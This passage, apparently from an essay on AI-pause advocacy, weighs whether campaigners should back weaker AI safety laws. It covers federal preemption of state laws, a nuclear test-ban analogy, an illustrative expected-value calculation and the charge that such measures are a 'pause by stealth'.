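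PauseAI's worry about bad compromises also applies to small measures, since a weak law could make people think the problem had been solved. Hashim (2026), writing from outside the movement, makes a similar argument in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* about a draft that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. He considers the draft weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and fears it could block stronger regulation later.

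A weak federal law does the most damage when it overrides stronger state laws. The draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws on AI model development. Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) objected that the draft wouldn't require any company to "keep a dangerous product off the market" in exchange. The three newer bills avoid this problem by leaving stronger state laws in place.

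A partial success can help and still take pressure off governments, as happened with nuclear testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public, and the protest movement faded. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more tests than they had before the treaty, all of them underground. Countries didn't agree on a complete ban until 1996, and it still isn't in force.

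How much this risk matters depends on how likely a pause is. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a pause and 5% with one, and a small measure cuts the risk without a pause to 19%. If campaigners have a 10% chance of winning a pause, the measure is worth having as long as that chance stays above about 3.6%. If they have a 50% chance, it must stay above about 46%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that campaigners can accept more compromises while a pause looks unlikely, and should be more careful as one becomes more likely.

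Opponents can also call the smaller measures a pause by stealth, but the data centre bill's sponsors openly call it a pause, and PauseAI is open about wanting copyright rules partly to slow AI. The charge fits the SAFE AI Act somewhat better, because the sponsors' press release emphasises transparency and emergency powers without mentioning the power to limit the growth of capabilities. The charge hardly applies to whistleblower protection or outside testing, which would slow a company only if they revealed a reason to slow down.

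Being open about the aim also protects campaigners from losing allies later. An author who supports a ban on AI companies using copyrighted work to get paid for their own may be satisfied once the companies buy licences, and residents who object to a data centre may drop their opposition if the owner pays for a new power plant.
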